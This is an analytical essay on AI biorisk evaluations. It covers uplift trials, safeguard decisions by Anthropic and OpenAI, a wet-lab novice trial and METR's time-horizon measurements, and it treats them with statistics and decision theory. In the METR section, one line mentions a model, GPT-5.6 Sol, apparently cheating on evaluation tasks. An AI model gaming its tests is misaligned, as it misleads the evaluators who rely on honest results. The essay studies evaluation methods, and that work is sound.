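Opus 4 passed a rule-in level on only one of these tests. The virology scores count the best of five attempts. On the knowledge questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18, but Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. The Virology Capabilities Test was uninformative because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the expert average. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte spent three days testing the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some steps towards a weapon, but still made errors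 that would have stopped many attackers.

Sonnet 4 scored between the two benchmarks on both virology tasks, a range where Anthropic's rules call for more evaluation. The company cleared it on the evidence as a whole. "Ruled out" was therefore an overall judgement that did not require a model to pass every test.

### The planning trial

The first test in the table was an uplift study. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists this trial for Anthropic and none for the six other developers it compares.

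The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13% and the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%. Every participant made at least one critical error.

The uplift from Opus 4 was 2.53 times, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic considered acceptable. Someone deciding on deployment who saw only those two numbers would have cleared the model. Anthropic judged the result too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger, and the arithmetic supports that judgment. If the control group's true average had been 22.5% rather than 25%, the 63% scored with Opus 4 would have been exactly 2.8 times as high.

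Anthropic does not define the "±" in its description of the trial. The table below covers three common meanings, assuming that each group had nine people and that the logarithm of the uplift is normally distributed.

| Meaning of "±" | 95% range for Opus 4's uplift | Chance that Opus 4 is above 2.8 | Chance that Sonnet 4 is above 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8 to 3.6 | 29% | 0.5% |
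| 95% confidence interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 36% | 5% |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 43% | 20% |

The missing definition matters most for Sonnet 4, the model that Anthropic cleared. Its chance of being above the acceptable level could be negligible or one in five, depending on the interpretation. For Opus 4, the chance is roughly one in three under any interpretation.

The upper benchmark may have been impossible to reach. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a critique from the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that five times the control score would be 125%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores. If scores stopped at 100%, a perfect group would have reached only 4 times the control score. Anthropic's alternative benchmark, a gain of 80 percentage points, would also have been impossible, because the largest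 possible gain would have been 75. In that case, the trial could have failed to clear a model, but no result could have shown a significant added risk.

### "Could not rule out" as a cost-loss rule

A trial with groups of nine people cannot bring the probability of danger down to zero, so "ruled out" has to mean that the remaining probability is too small to justify the safeguards.

The ASL-3 safeguards imposed a fairly small burden compared with the harm they were meant to prevent. Separate AI models called classifiers check requests and answers, and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They sometimes block legitimate questions, and they require additional computing power, an amount Anthropic calls moderate. Vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. It could relax the safeguards later if further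 testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

Suppose that all this costs $50 million a year, that a catastrophic attack would cost $1 trillion, and that the safeguards would prevent half of the expected loss. These figures are invented, but they show the scale. The safeguards are worth having if the yearly probability of an attack caused by an unprotected release is above

$50 million / (0.5 × $1 trillion) = 0.01%.

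That probability is the chance that the model is over the danger line, multiplied by the yearly chance of an attack if it is. If the yearly chance of an attack is 0.1%, the safeguards are worth having once there is a 10% chance that the model is over the line. A one-in-three chance for Opus 4 is well above that cut-off, and a 5% chance for Sonnet 4 is below it. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1%, the cut-off falls to 1%, and Sonnet 4 should probably have had the safeguards too.

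This calculation uses 2.8 times the control score as the threshold for danger, and Anthropic calls text-based trials much weaker than real-world evidence. The threshold could be too high or too low.

Cancelling the release would have been a different choice. Write C for the yearly cost of the safeguards, K for the cost of cancelling, e for the share of the loss that the safeguards prevent and p for the yearly probability of an attack. Releasing with safeguards has an expected cost of C + (1 − e)pL, so cancelling is better only if

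p > (K − C) / [(1 − e)L].

If cancelling costs $5 billion a year in lost revenue and lost benefits to users, the cut-off is about 1%, a hundred times higher than for the safeguards. With a one-in-three chance that Opus 4 is over the line, p is about 0.033%, and the three options compare as follows:

| Action | Expected yearly cost | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Release without the safeguards | $333 million | below 0.01% |
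| Release with the safeguards | $217 million | between 0.01% and 1% |
| Cancel the release | $5 billion | above 1% |

Better safeguards widen the middle range. If they prevented 90% of the loss, cancelling would make sense only above about 5%. The formula also assumes that cancelling removes the whole risk, which it would not do if attackers could use a rival's model instead.

A finding that danger could not be ruled out is therefore enough to justify a filter, but it is almost no help to the people deciding whether to cancel a deployment. The probability of harm could be 0.02% or 2%, and those call for different actions.

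A company that expected to bear only $20 billion of the $1 trillion would have a cut-off of 0.5% and might reject even the filter. This is a good reason to want companies to commit to such rules before they see the results.

### What the tests show about real weapons

Ho and Berg examined the biological evaluations of eight AI companies and concluded that these evaluations do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models had saturated most of the public ones. A low score on such a benchmark is good evidence of low risk, but a high score is ambiguous. The other tests were hard to judge because the companies published little about them. Companies also have a reason to test lightly, since a worrying result brings restrictions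 on their products.

Their other objection is that a written plan does not test the manual skill that comes from laboratory practice, or whether an attacker could get into a suitable laboratory. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate both obstacles, since many people already have access to laboratories, and expert virologists do not seem to treat manual skill as the main barrier.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory test that the company ran in 2024. Eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took the strong performance as a sign that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many had suggested. A test of eight people doing easy tasks is weak evidence about both Claude's effect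 and the importance of hands-on skill. The next section covers a larger laboratory trial from 2025.

Despite these criticisms, Ho and Berg thought the ASL-3 decision was largely justified, because the evidence made the danger plausible and nobody could rule it out. Evidence can be far too weak to show that a model is dangerous and still leave a probability above 0.01% that it is.

### A changed commitment

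Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* makes a separate criticism about ASL-4, the next level up. It says that in 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including both capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching those thresholds. When Opus 4 came out, the policy had high-level thresholds for ASL-4 but no such detailed tests.

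Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. It pointed to its published version history and to a rule that its board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable. Obsolete found the promise's removal shown in a marked-up document linked from the version history, but not in the main summary of changes.

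On that timeline, Anthropic did not drop the promise at the last minute to release Opus 4. The change still weakens the company's claim that it could confidently rule out ASL-4 for the model. Anthropic also described its work on the ASL-4 dangers as preliminary and open to revision. Opus 4 may well have been far below any sensible threshold, but readers can't check how far while the company is still defining the threshold.

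### OpenAI's ChatGPT agent

OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run software. A model meets the company's threshold for "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *AI and biological risk* matches this threshold to Anthropic's for ASL-3. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but treated it as High and switched on the safeguards for that level. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who thought a release without them would have been "deeply irresponsible".

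The test results were mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on a set of virology problems. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it scored above them but below the median expert. In SecureBio's hardest biology test, it answered 4 of 10 selected questions correctly, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. If the questions were equally hard, a model no better than o3 would get at least 4 right about 5% of the time.

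OpenAI gave a reason for acting that Anthropic had not stressed. Its earlier models were already just short of the threshold, and a series of small improvements could carry a model across it without any single step looking important. Suppose each of five new models scores 3 points higher than the last on a test, and each score has a margin of error of 8 points. The margin for the difference between two scores is about 11 points, so no model is clearly better than the one before it, but the fifth is 15 points above the starting point. An evaluator who compares each model only with its predecessor may never warn anyone. Also comparing each model with a fixed, older one would avoid this.

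OpenAI also warned that its 95% confidence intervals could be too narrow, because they leave out some of the variation between problems.

The card gave no probability that the model was over the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card then used almost the same sentence about the lack of definitive evidence for gpt-5-thinking, so a reader could not tell whether the risk had risen. It was also unclear how much protection the decision brought. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review, complained that OpenAI had not said whether its security met its own standard for High models. Security matters because filters do little against someone who steals the model and removes them.

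### Claude Mythos 5 and the higher threshold

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds that it later applied to Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the underlying model as having reached CB-1, although it found this hard to say with full confidence. It concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and placed Mythos 5 near the threshold.

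The strongest evidence that Claude Opus 4 might have crossed the threshold came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

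Six teams are few, but the result is still informative. If Mythos 5 had wiped out the specialists' advantage completely, the top two places would both go to non-specialists 20% of the time:

3/6 × 2/5 = 0.2.

Suppose instead that specialists kept an advantage and were three times as likely as non-specialists to take each place in the ranking. The chance would then be

3/12 × 2/11 ≈ 0.045.

The result is about 4.4 times as likely in the first case as in the second. A decision-maker who had given the first case a 10% chance and the second 90% should raise the 10% to about 33%. However, no teams worked without the model, so specialists may never have had much of an advantage on this task.

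Anthropic weighed this against weaknesses that it thought ruled out CB-2. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it often carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. In another trial, five teams drew up catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also could not test whether the model's biological designs would work.

The company then restricted the model anyway. It gave Fable 5, the public version, classifiers that pass requests about advanced biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and it planned to give vetted users access to the full biological capabilities. It admitted that it had put wide coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered the switch. But a false alarm hurts users less when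 they get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal, so the filter is justified at a lower probability of harm.

### What "not crossed" leaves out

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* uses Mythos 5 to argue that thresholds like CB-2 bias companies towards concluding that a model hasn't crossed them. Nobody can ethically test whether a model could help create a new weapon from start to finish, so all the evidence is indirect. A company needs evidence about the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but one missing step is enough to conclude that it hasn't. The essay proposes extra warning levels, fixed in advance and tied to measurable results, such as how much time a model saves in an uplift trial.

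Anthropic published the results on both sides, called the decision close and acted on its concerns. Someone who read the full card, and not just the verdict, would be unlikely to conclude that Mythos 5 was safely below the threshold.

Someone who received only the verdict would be much worse off, because "not crossed", if it means "probably not crossed", could describe either a 2% or a 40% chance that the model had crossed the threshold. Under the invented figures used for Opus 4, a 40% chance would easily justify safeguards, but a 2% chance would not. Anthropic's overall conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from new weapons was low but higher than for any previous model, is more helpful, but "low" could still mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

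Extra warning levels would narrow these ranges, and the advance commitment would make it harder to explain away an awkward result. Each level would still need an error margin, because the evidence near CB-2 comes largely from small groups of experts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the successor's assessment also depends on human-intensive evaluations. With six teams, a model could easily land on the wrong side of a warning level by chance.

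Anthropic argues in the card that whether a model has crossed the threshold matters less once the company has the safeguards to keep the risk low. This is right for the filter, because the company would switch it on either way. But the threshold still matters for security. Anthropic kept its existing controls for Mythos 5, and thought that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting at the model's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing it. Whether to pay for stronger security depends on how likely the model is to be over the CB-2 threshold, and the card gives no figure for that.

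## A null result with a wide interval: the 2025 wet-lab trial

Anthropic's planning trial graded written plans, and its own laboratory test had only eight participants. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger test of whether AI models help novices with practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports no statistically significant effect on the main measure. But the interval around that result runs from a large drop in success to more than a doubling, so the trial doesn't rule out a large effect in either direction.

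### Eight weeks at the bench

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). These models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI before the assignment, then up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use.

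The five tasks used harmless materials to imitate steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three made up the core sequence: keeping human cells alive through several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA into larger rings (cloning), and getting cells to produce a harmless virus. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard. The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

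In the table, the risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
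| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, five without models and four with them. The P-value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the models about 76% of the time. Two more completions in the group with models would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

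The researchers had planned for far more people to finish. Their pilot simulations assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would do so, or about 14 and 31 people. The success rate for cell culture without models was 55%, close to the assumed 53%. Most of the shortfall came from cloning, where they had assumed success rates of 58.5% without models and 85.5% with them, and from virus production, where they had assumed 42% and 63%.

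The trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference between the planned rates. Given the internet group's actual rate, Hong and colleagues estimated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a completion rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (about 17%).

"No significant effect" is therefore weak evidence against a doubling. Take someone who had thought no effect and a doubling of the odds equally likely, and who then heard only that the result was not significant. A non-significant result has a 95% chance of occurring if there is no effect and a 64% chance if the odds double, so this person should still give the doubling a probability of

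0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%.

The figure for a tripling is 22%. Someone who also saw the counts should lower both figures, because more people finished without the models than with them.

### Why 0.79 and 1.42 can both be right

After seeing the results, the researchers fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. It assumes that the tasks have something in common, so results from cell culture, where 95 people succeeded, also affect the estimate for virus production, where only 23 did. The model also allows for some participants being better than others across all the tasks.

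| Quantity | Risk ratio | 95% range | Probability that AI models help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, from the raw counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 (confidence interval) | – |
| Core sequence, from the statistical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 (credible interval) | 78% |
| A typical task, from the statistical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 (credible interval) | 85.5% |

The 0.79 describes nine completions, while the 1.42 is a prediction of how much AI would help new participants with a new task of the same kind. The prediction is above 1 largely because the group with AI did better on four of the five tasks.

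Both ranges end at 2.62 by coincidence. The first has a low centre and is very wide, with an upper end 11 times its lower end, while the second has a higher centre and an upper end only 3.5 times its lower end. A decision-maker who compared only the upper ends would miss that the extra data made a large reduction in novices' success look unlikely.

The fairest comparison is between 0.79 and 1.32, since both describe the core sequence. Getting from 0.79 to 1.32 requires assuming that help with one task predicts help with another. Cloning gives some reason to doubt this, because the AI models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. The researchers also chose the statistical model after the trial, although the three alternatives they tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

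None of these ranges includes uncertainty about the scoring rules. After the study ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because they had supplied participants with too little DNA to reach the original mark. They did this before they knew who was in which group, so the change is unlikely to have favoured either group, but a different pass mark would have given different counts.

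### Three headlines from the same data

Active Site's summary of the trial includes all three conclusions that the data support: no significant effect, probably a modest benefit, and no sign of a large one.

"No significant effect" is the easiest summary to defend, since it reports the registered measure and requires no further modelling. But it is also the one readers are most likely to mistake for "no effect", when the interval is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

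The evidence for "probably a modest benefit" comes from the statistical model and from how far people got before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than leading in 21 of 22 independent comparisons, because someone who never starts a task fails every step in it. A separate analysis that allows for this put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

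Whether "large effects unlikely" is true depends on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The planning assumptions of 18.8% and 40.4% imply a ratio of 2.15, which is inside both intervals that end at 2.62. They also imply a gain of 21.6 percentage points, which is well above the 95% confidence interval for the actual difference (−9.9 to +6.9 points). The trial is therefore strong evidence against the assumed gain in points, but not against the assumed ratio. Percentage points are the better guide to how many extra novices would succeed under the same conditions. The ratio may be better where the base rate differs, for instance because people have longer to practise, but nobody has tested whether it carries over.

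Reporting a probability would spare readers from guessing what "large" means. If the uncertainty in the statistical model follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published 78% closely, there is a 7% chance that AI at least doubled the completion rate for the core sequence. For a typical task, the chance is 13%. There is almost no chance of a fivefold effect in either case. A decision-maker who would take a precaution against a 5% chance of a doubling should therefore take it, despite the null headline result.

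### Significance as a rule for action

The health economist Karl Claxton argued in 1999 that statistical significance is the wrong rule for choosing between treatments. A health service has to give its patients one treatment or the other, and on average it does best by choosing the one with the higher expected benefit, however uncertain the difference. If a new treatment has the higher expected benefit but the service waits for a significant result before adopting it, the patients it treats in the meantime can expect worse outcomes. Claxton argued that uncertainty matters instead for the separate decision of whether more research is worth its cost.

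The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose a filter is worth having if AI raises novices' success rate by at least 20%, and that the harm grows in proportion to the rise. The estimate of 1.32 supports using the filter, but someone who waits for a significant result would leave it off. A 5% significance test limits false alarms to one in 20 but doesn't limit false reassurance. If AI had doubled the odds of success, this trial would have had a 64% chance of giving false reassurance. That is a poor balance of errors when the filter imposes little burden and the harm would be catastrophic.

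The case for keeping significance tests starts from the question of who supplies the expected benefit. A company that wanted to release a model could quote the 0.79. A campaigner for restrictions could quote the result for cell culture among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where AI raised the success rate by 28% with a P-value of 0.025. Among all 153 participants, the P-value for the same task was 0.059. With five independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one "significant" result is

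1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%,

and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for this. A test of one measure, chosen in advance, stops both sides from picking the number they like.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different acts. Before researchers announce that AI helps novices build viruses, they should have evidence that would rarely arise by chance, because other people will rely on the claim. Someone choosing a filter has to decide even without such evidence, and should compare the expected losses of each option. Evaluators can keep most of the protection against selective reporting by registering the decision model in advance too, including its prior assumptions.

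They could also reverse the burden of proof by asking whether the data show that uplift is below an unacceptable level. The trial passes if that level is a tripling, because all three ranges end below 3, but fails if it is a doubling. Anthropic took a similar approach when it refused to clear Claude Opus 4 on a result just below its limit. Such a test still uses a fixed error rate, though the right rate depends on the downsides of the precaution.

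### Much larger uplift on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) came out the same month the trial was published and found a far larger effect on work that people can do at a desk. In the study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one task each under one condition.

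Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The two measures are close when success is rare but can differ greatly when it is common. If accuracy had risen from 50% to 80%, the odds ratio would have been 4, although people would have got only 1.6 times as many answers right.

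On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, compared with 22% for experts who had only the internet. The exception was a long virology design task, on which novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. The researchers had given everyone the paper that the task was based on, and they suspect that this made much of AI's potential help unnecessary.

The two studies used many of the same AI models, so differences between models are unlikely to explain much of the gap. A natural explanation is that novices lack manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits that explanation.

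Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, went through the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the cloning task. Before doing any manual work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which they did entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a workable method in their final attempt, so the success rate in the manual work may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%).

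This gives a rough ceiling for what better advice could have achieved. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet group. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who chose the wrong pieces may also have been less skilled at the bench.

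### From completion rates to outbreaks

A completion rate does not directly measure the probability of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 77 people to link the two. They were 30 "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the results.

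Before they saw the trial's results, the forecasters' median predictions were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. The forecasters also gave a median probability of 0.3% that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, defined as one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

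Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer AI models. Assuming that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, their median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

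These forecasts cover accidents, such as a leak from a laboratory, as well as deliberate attacks. The differences between them are judgements, and nobody has measured a causal effect of AI on outbreaks. Forecasters would also take a fivefold uplift as a sign that AI was advancing faster than they had thought, which could worry them for other reasons. It would therefore be wrong to treat the whole rise from 0.3% to 0.7% as risk that safeguards on AI models could remove.

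To see whether the fall from 0.3% to 0.2% should change a decision, take $1 trillion as the loss from an outbreak. The expected loss falls from $3 billion to $2 billion a year. Suppose that a general biosecurity measure would prevent a tenth of such outbreaks. It is worth up to $300 million a year at the first probability and $200 million at the second. If it costs $250 million, its cutoff is

$250 million / (0.1 × $1 trillion) = 0.25%,

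and the trial changes the decision. If it costs $50 million or $1 billion, the trial makes no difference.

That calculation uses medians, but expected loss depends on the mean. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. Together with the median, those figures imply a mean of at least about 0.33%, and a few high answers could have made it much higher. Parry and colleagues give only the median for the second survey, so a decision-maker who trusts all the forecasters equally can't tell whether the mean also fell below 0.25%. They report that the forecasts were much closer together the second time, possibly because the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results.

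### What a second trial would be worth

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post for METR by Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial. A value-of-information analysis is one way to judge whether a repeat would be worth that much.

Suppose that newer AI models produce either a fivefold uplift or none, and that the decider gives the fivefold uplift a 10% chance. This is more pessimistic than the forecasters, whose median prediction for a 2026 repeat was that 7% of the AI group would succeed. Suppose also that a fivefold uplift would add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk, the gap between 0.3% and 0.7%, and that strict vetting of everyone who asks AI models about advanced biology would halve that increase. Vetting would then save $2 billion a year if the uplift is real. If vetting costs $500 million a year, it is worthwhile only when the chance of a fivefold uplift is above 25%,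 so a decider who puts the chance at 10% should go without it.

A trial the size of the first would detect a rise from 5% to 25% about 95% of the time. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the possible results are:

| Result | Chance of this result | Chance of fivefold uplift afterwards | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 14% | 68% | Vet users |
| Not significant | 86% | 0.6% | Go without vetting |

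The average gain for each year that the result stays relevant is

0.095 × $2 billion − 0.14 × $500 million = $120 million,

where 0.095 is the chance that the uplift is real and the trial detects it. This is more than 60 times what the first trial cost. Righetti points out that four new frontier models came out while the first trial was running, so a result can go out of date quickly, but even one that was useful for only three months would be worth $30 million.

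The same trial could be worth nothing when deciding on a much cheaper precaution. If a filter costs $10 million a year and saves as much as the vetting, it is worthwhile at any chance of uplift above 0.5%. The chance is still 0.6% after a reassuring result, so the decider should turn on the filter regardless of what the trial finds.

The example also shows that reporting only a verdict can leave out information that would change the decision. A decision-maker who first put the chance of fivefold uplift at 1%, and heard only that the new result was significant, should raise it to 16%, which is too low to justify vetting. Suppose the report also gave the counts, with 19 successes among 77 people with AI and four among 76 without. Those counts are about 400 times as likely if the uplift is fivefold as they would be if both groups had the same success rate, so the decision-maker should instead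 raise the 1% to about 80%.

Righetti suggests running such trials perhaps twice a year and releasing models in between based on quicker tests. Developers could tighten safeguards if a later trial revealed a problem. This approach works only if a release can be reversed and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A company can add a filter to a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

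### Newer models, skilled users and longer projects

The trial's AI models were more than a year old by December 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and coped better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. However, *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of whether AI can plan complete cloning experiments, suggests that the improvement has limits. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest system in the test, passed 27% of the tasks that required a full laboratory protocol. Even with ten attempts at each, it failed 14 of the 50. It usually had the basic knowledge, but it often left in errors that an experienced biologist would have checked for.

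Only another laboratory trial could settle the matter, and no completed one appears to have been published since. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the developer Reflection published in November, describes a small trial in which novices planned on paper how to reconstruct a virus. Those who used Reflection's model, Beam, scored lower than those who used a rival model, Kimi K3, but the difference was not statistically significant and nobody tested the plans. Reflection's own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

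The effect on skilled users is also unknown. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit in cell culture. But 84% of their participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience, so the study mostly compared complete beginners with people who knew slightly more.

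Eight weeks may also have been too short. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that someone without a teacher needs weeks to learn basic manual techniques, weeks to months to run a whole procedure reliably, and years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. By that estimate, many participants ran out of time while still learning. The cell culture results support the estimate for basic techniques, since more than half of the participants with only the internet mastered cell culture.

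With more time, the AI group's lead at most steps might have turned into more completions, or the internet group might have caught up. A real attacker would also have to do work that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate steps into one project. AI could help with some of that work, but the trial did not measure how much.

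## When the test runs out of hard tasks: METR's time horizons

The wet-lab trial was hard to interpret because only nine people finished the core sequence. METR's best-known test has the opposite problem, because recent AI models fail so few of its tasks that the results no longer show how capable the models are.

METR's test measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes tasks of that length at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, so the results bear on whether AI could automate AI research. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's chart of these results helped win support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

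### How METR turns passes and failures into hours

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times professionals with about five years of experience and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, so 2 and 8 hours average to 4. For the 29% of the 228 tasks that have no usable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts every task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.

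METR next fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If a task takes people t hours, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β].

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The curve is so flat that it predicts a 33% chance of success even on a 40-hour task. A flat curve makes the horizon very sensitive to small errors in the measured success rate. If the true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, the horizon would be about 24 hours.

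To get a confidence interval, METR randomly draws groups of related tasks, allowing repeats, then tasks within each group and attempts within each task. It refits the curve to each new sample, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. This covers uncertainty from which tasks happen to be in the test, which METR considers the main source. It does not cover errors in the human times, the choice of curve, or doubts about how to score a model that cheats. That last problem later mattered a great deal for GPT-5.6 Sol.

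A model can also succeed every time at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail every time at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could retry without limit would therefore succeed at about two-thirds of these tasks. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would almost guarantee success on any one of them.

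### Three estimates near the ceiling

| Model | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h or more | 8.5 to 55 h | 3.4 or less |

For earlier models, the interval usually extended about a factor of two above and below the estimate. Mythos Preview also has a higher estimate than Opus 4.6 but a lower upper end, which makes little sense. A decision-maker who compared only the upper ends would wrongly rank Opus 4.6 above Mythos Preview.

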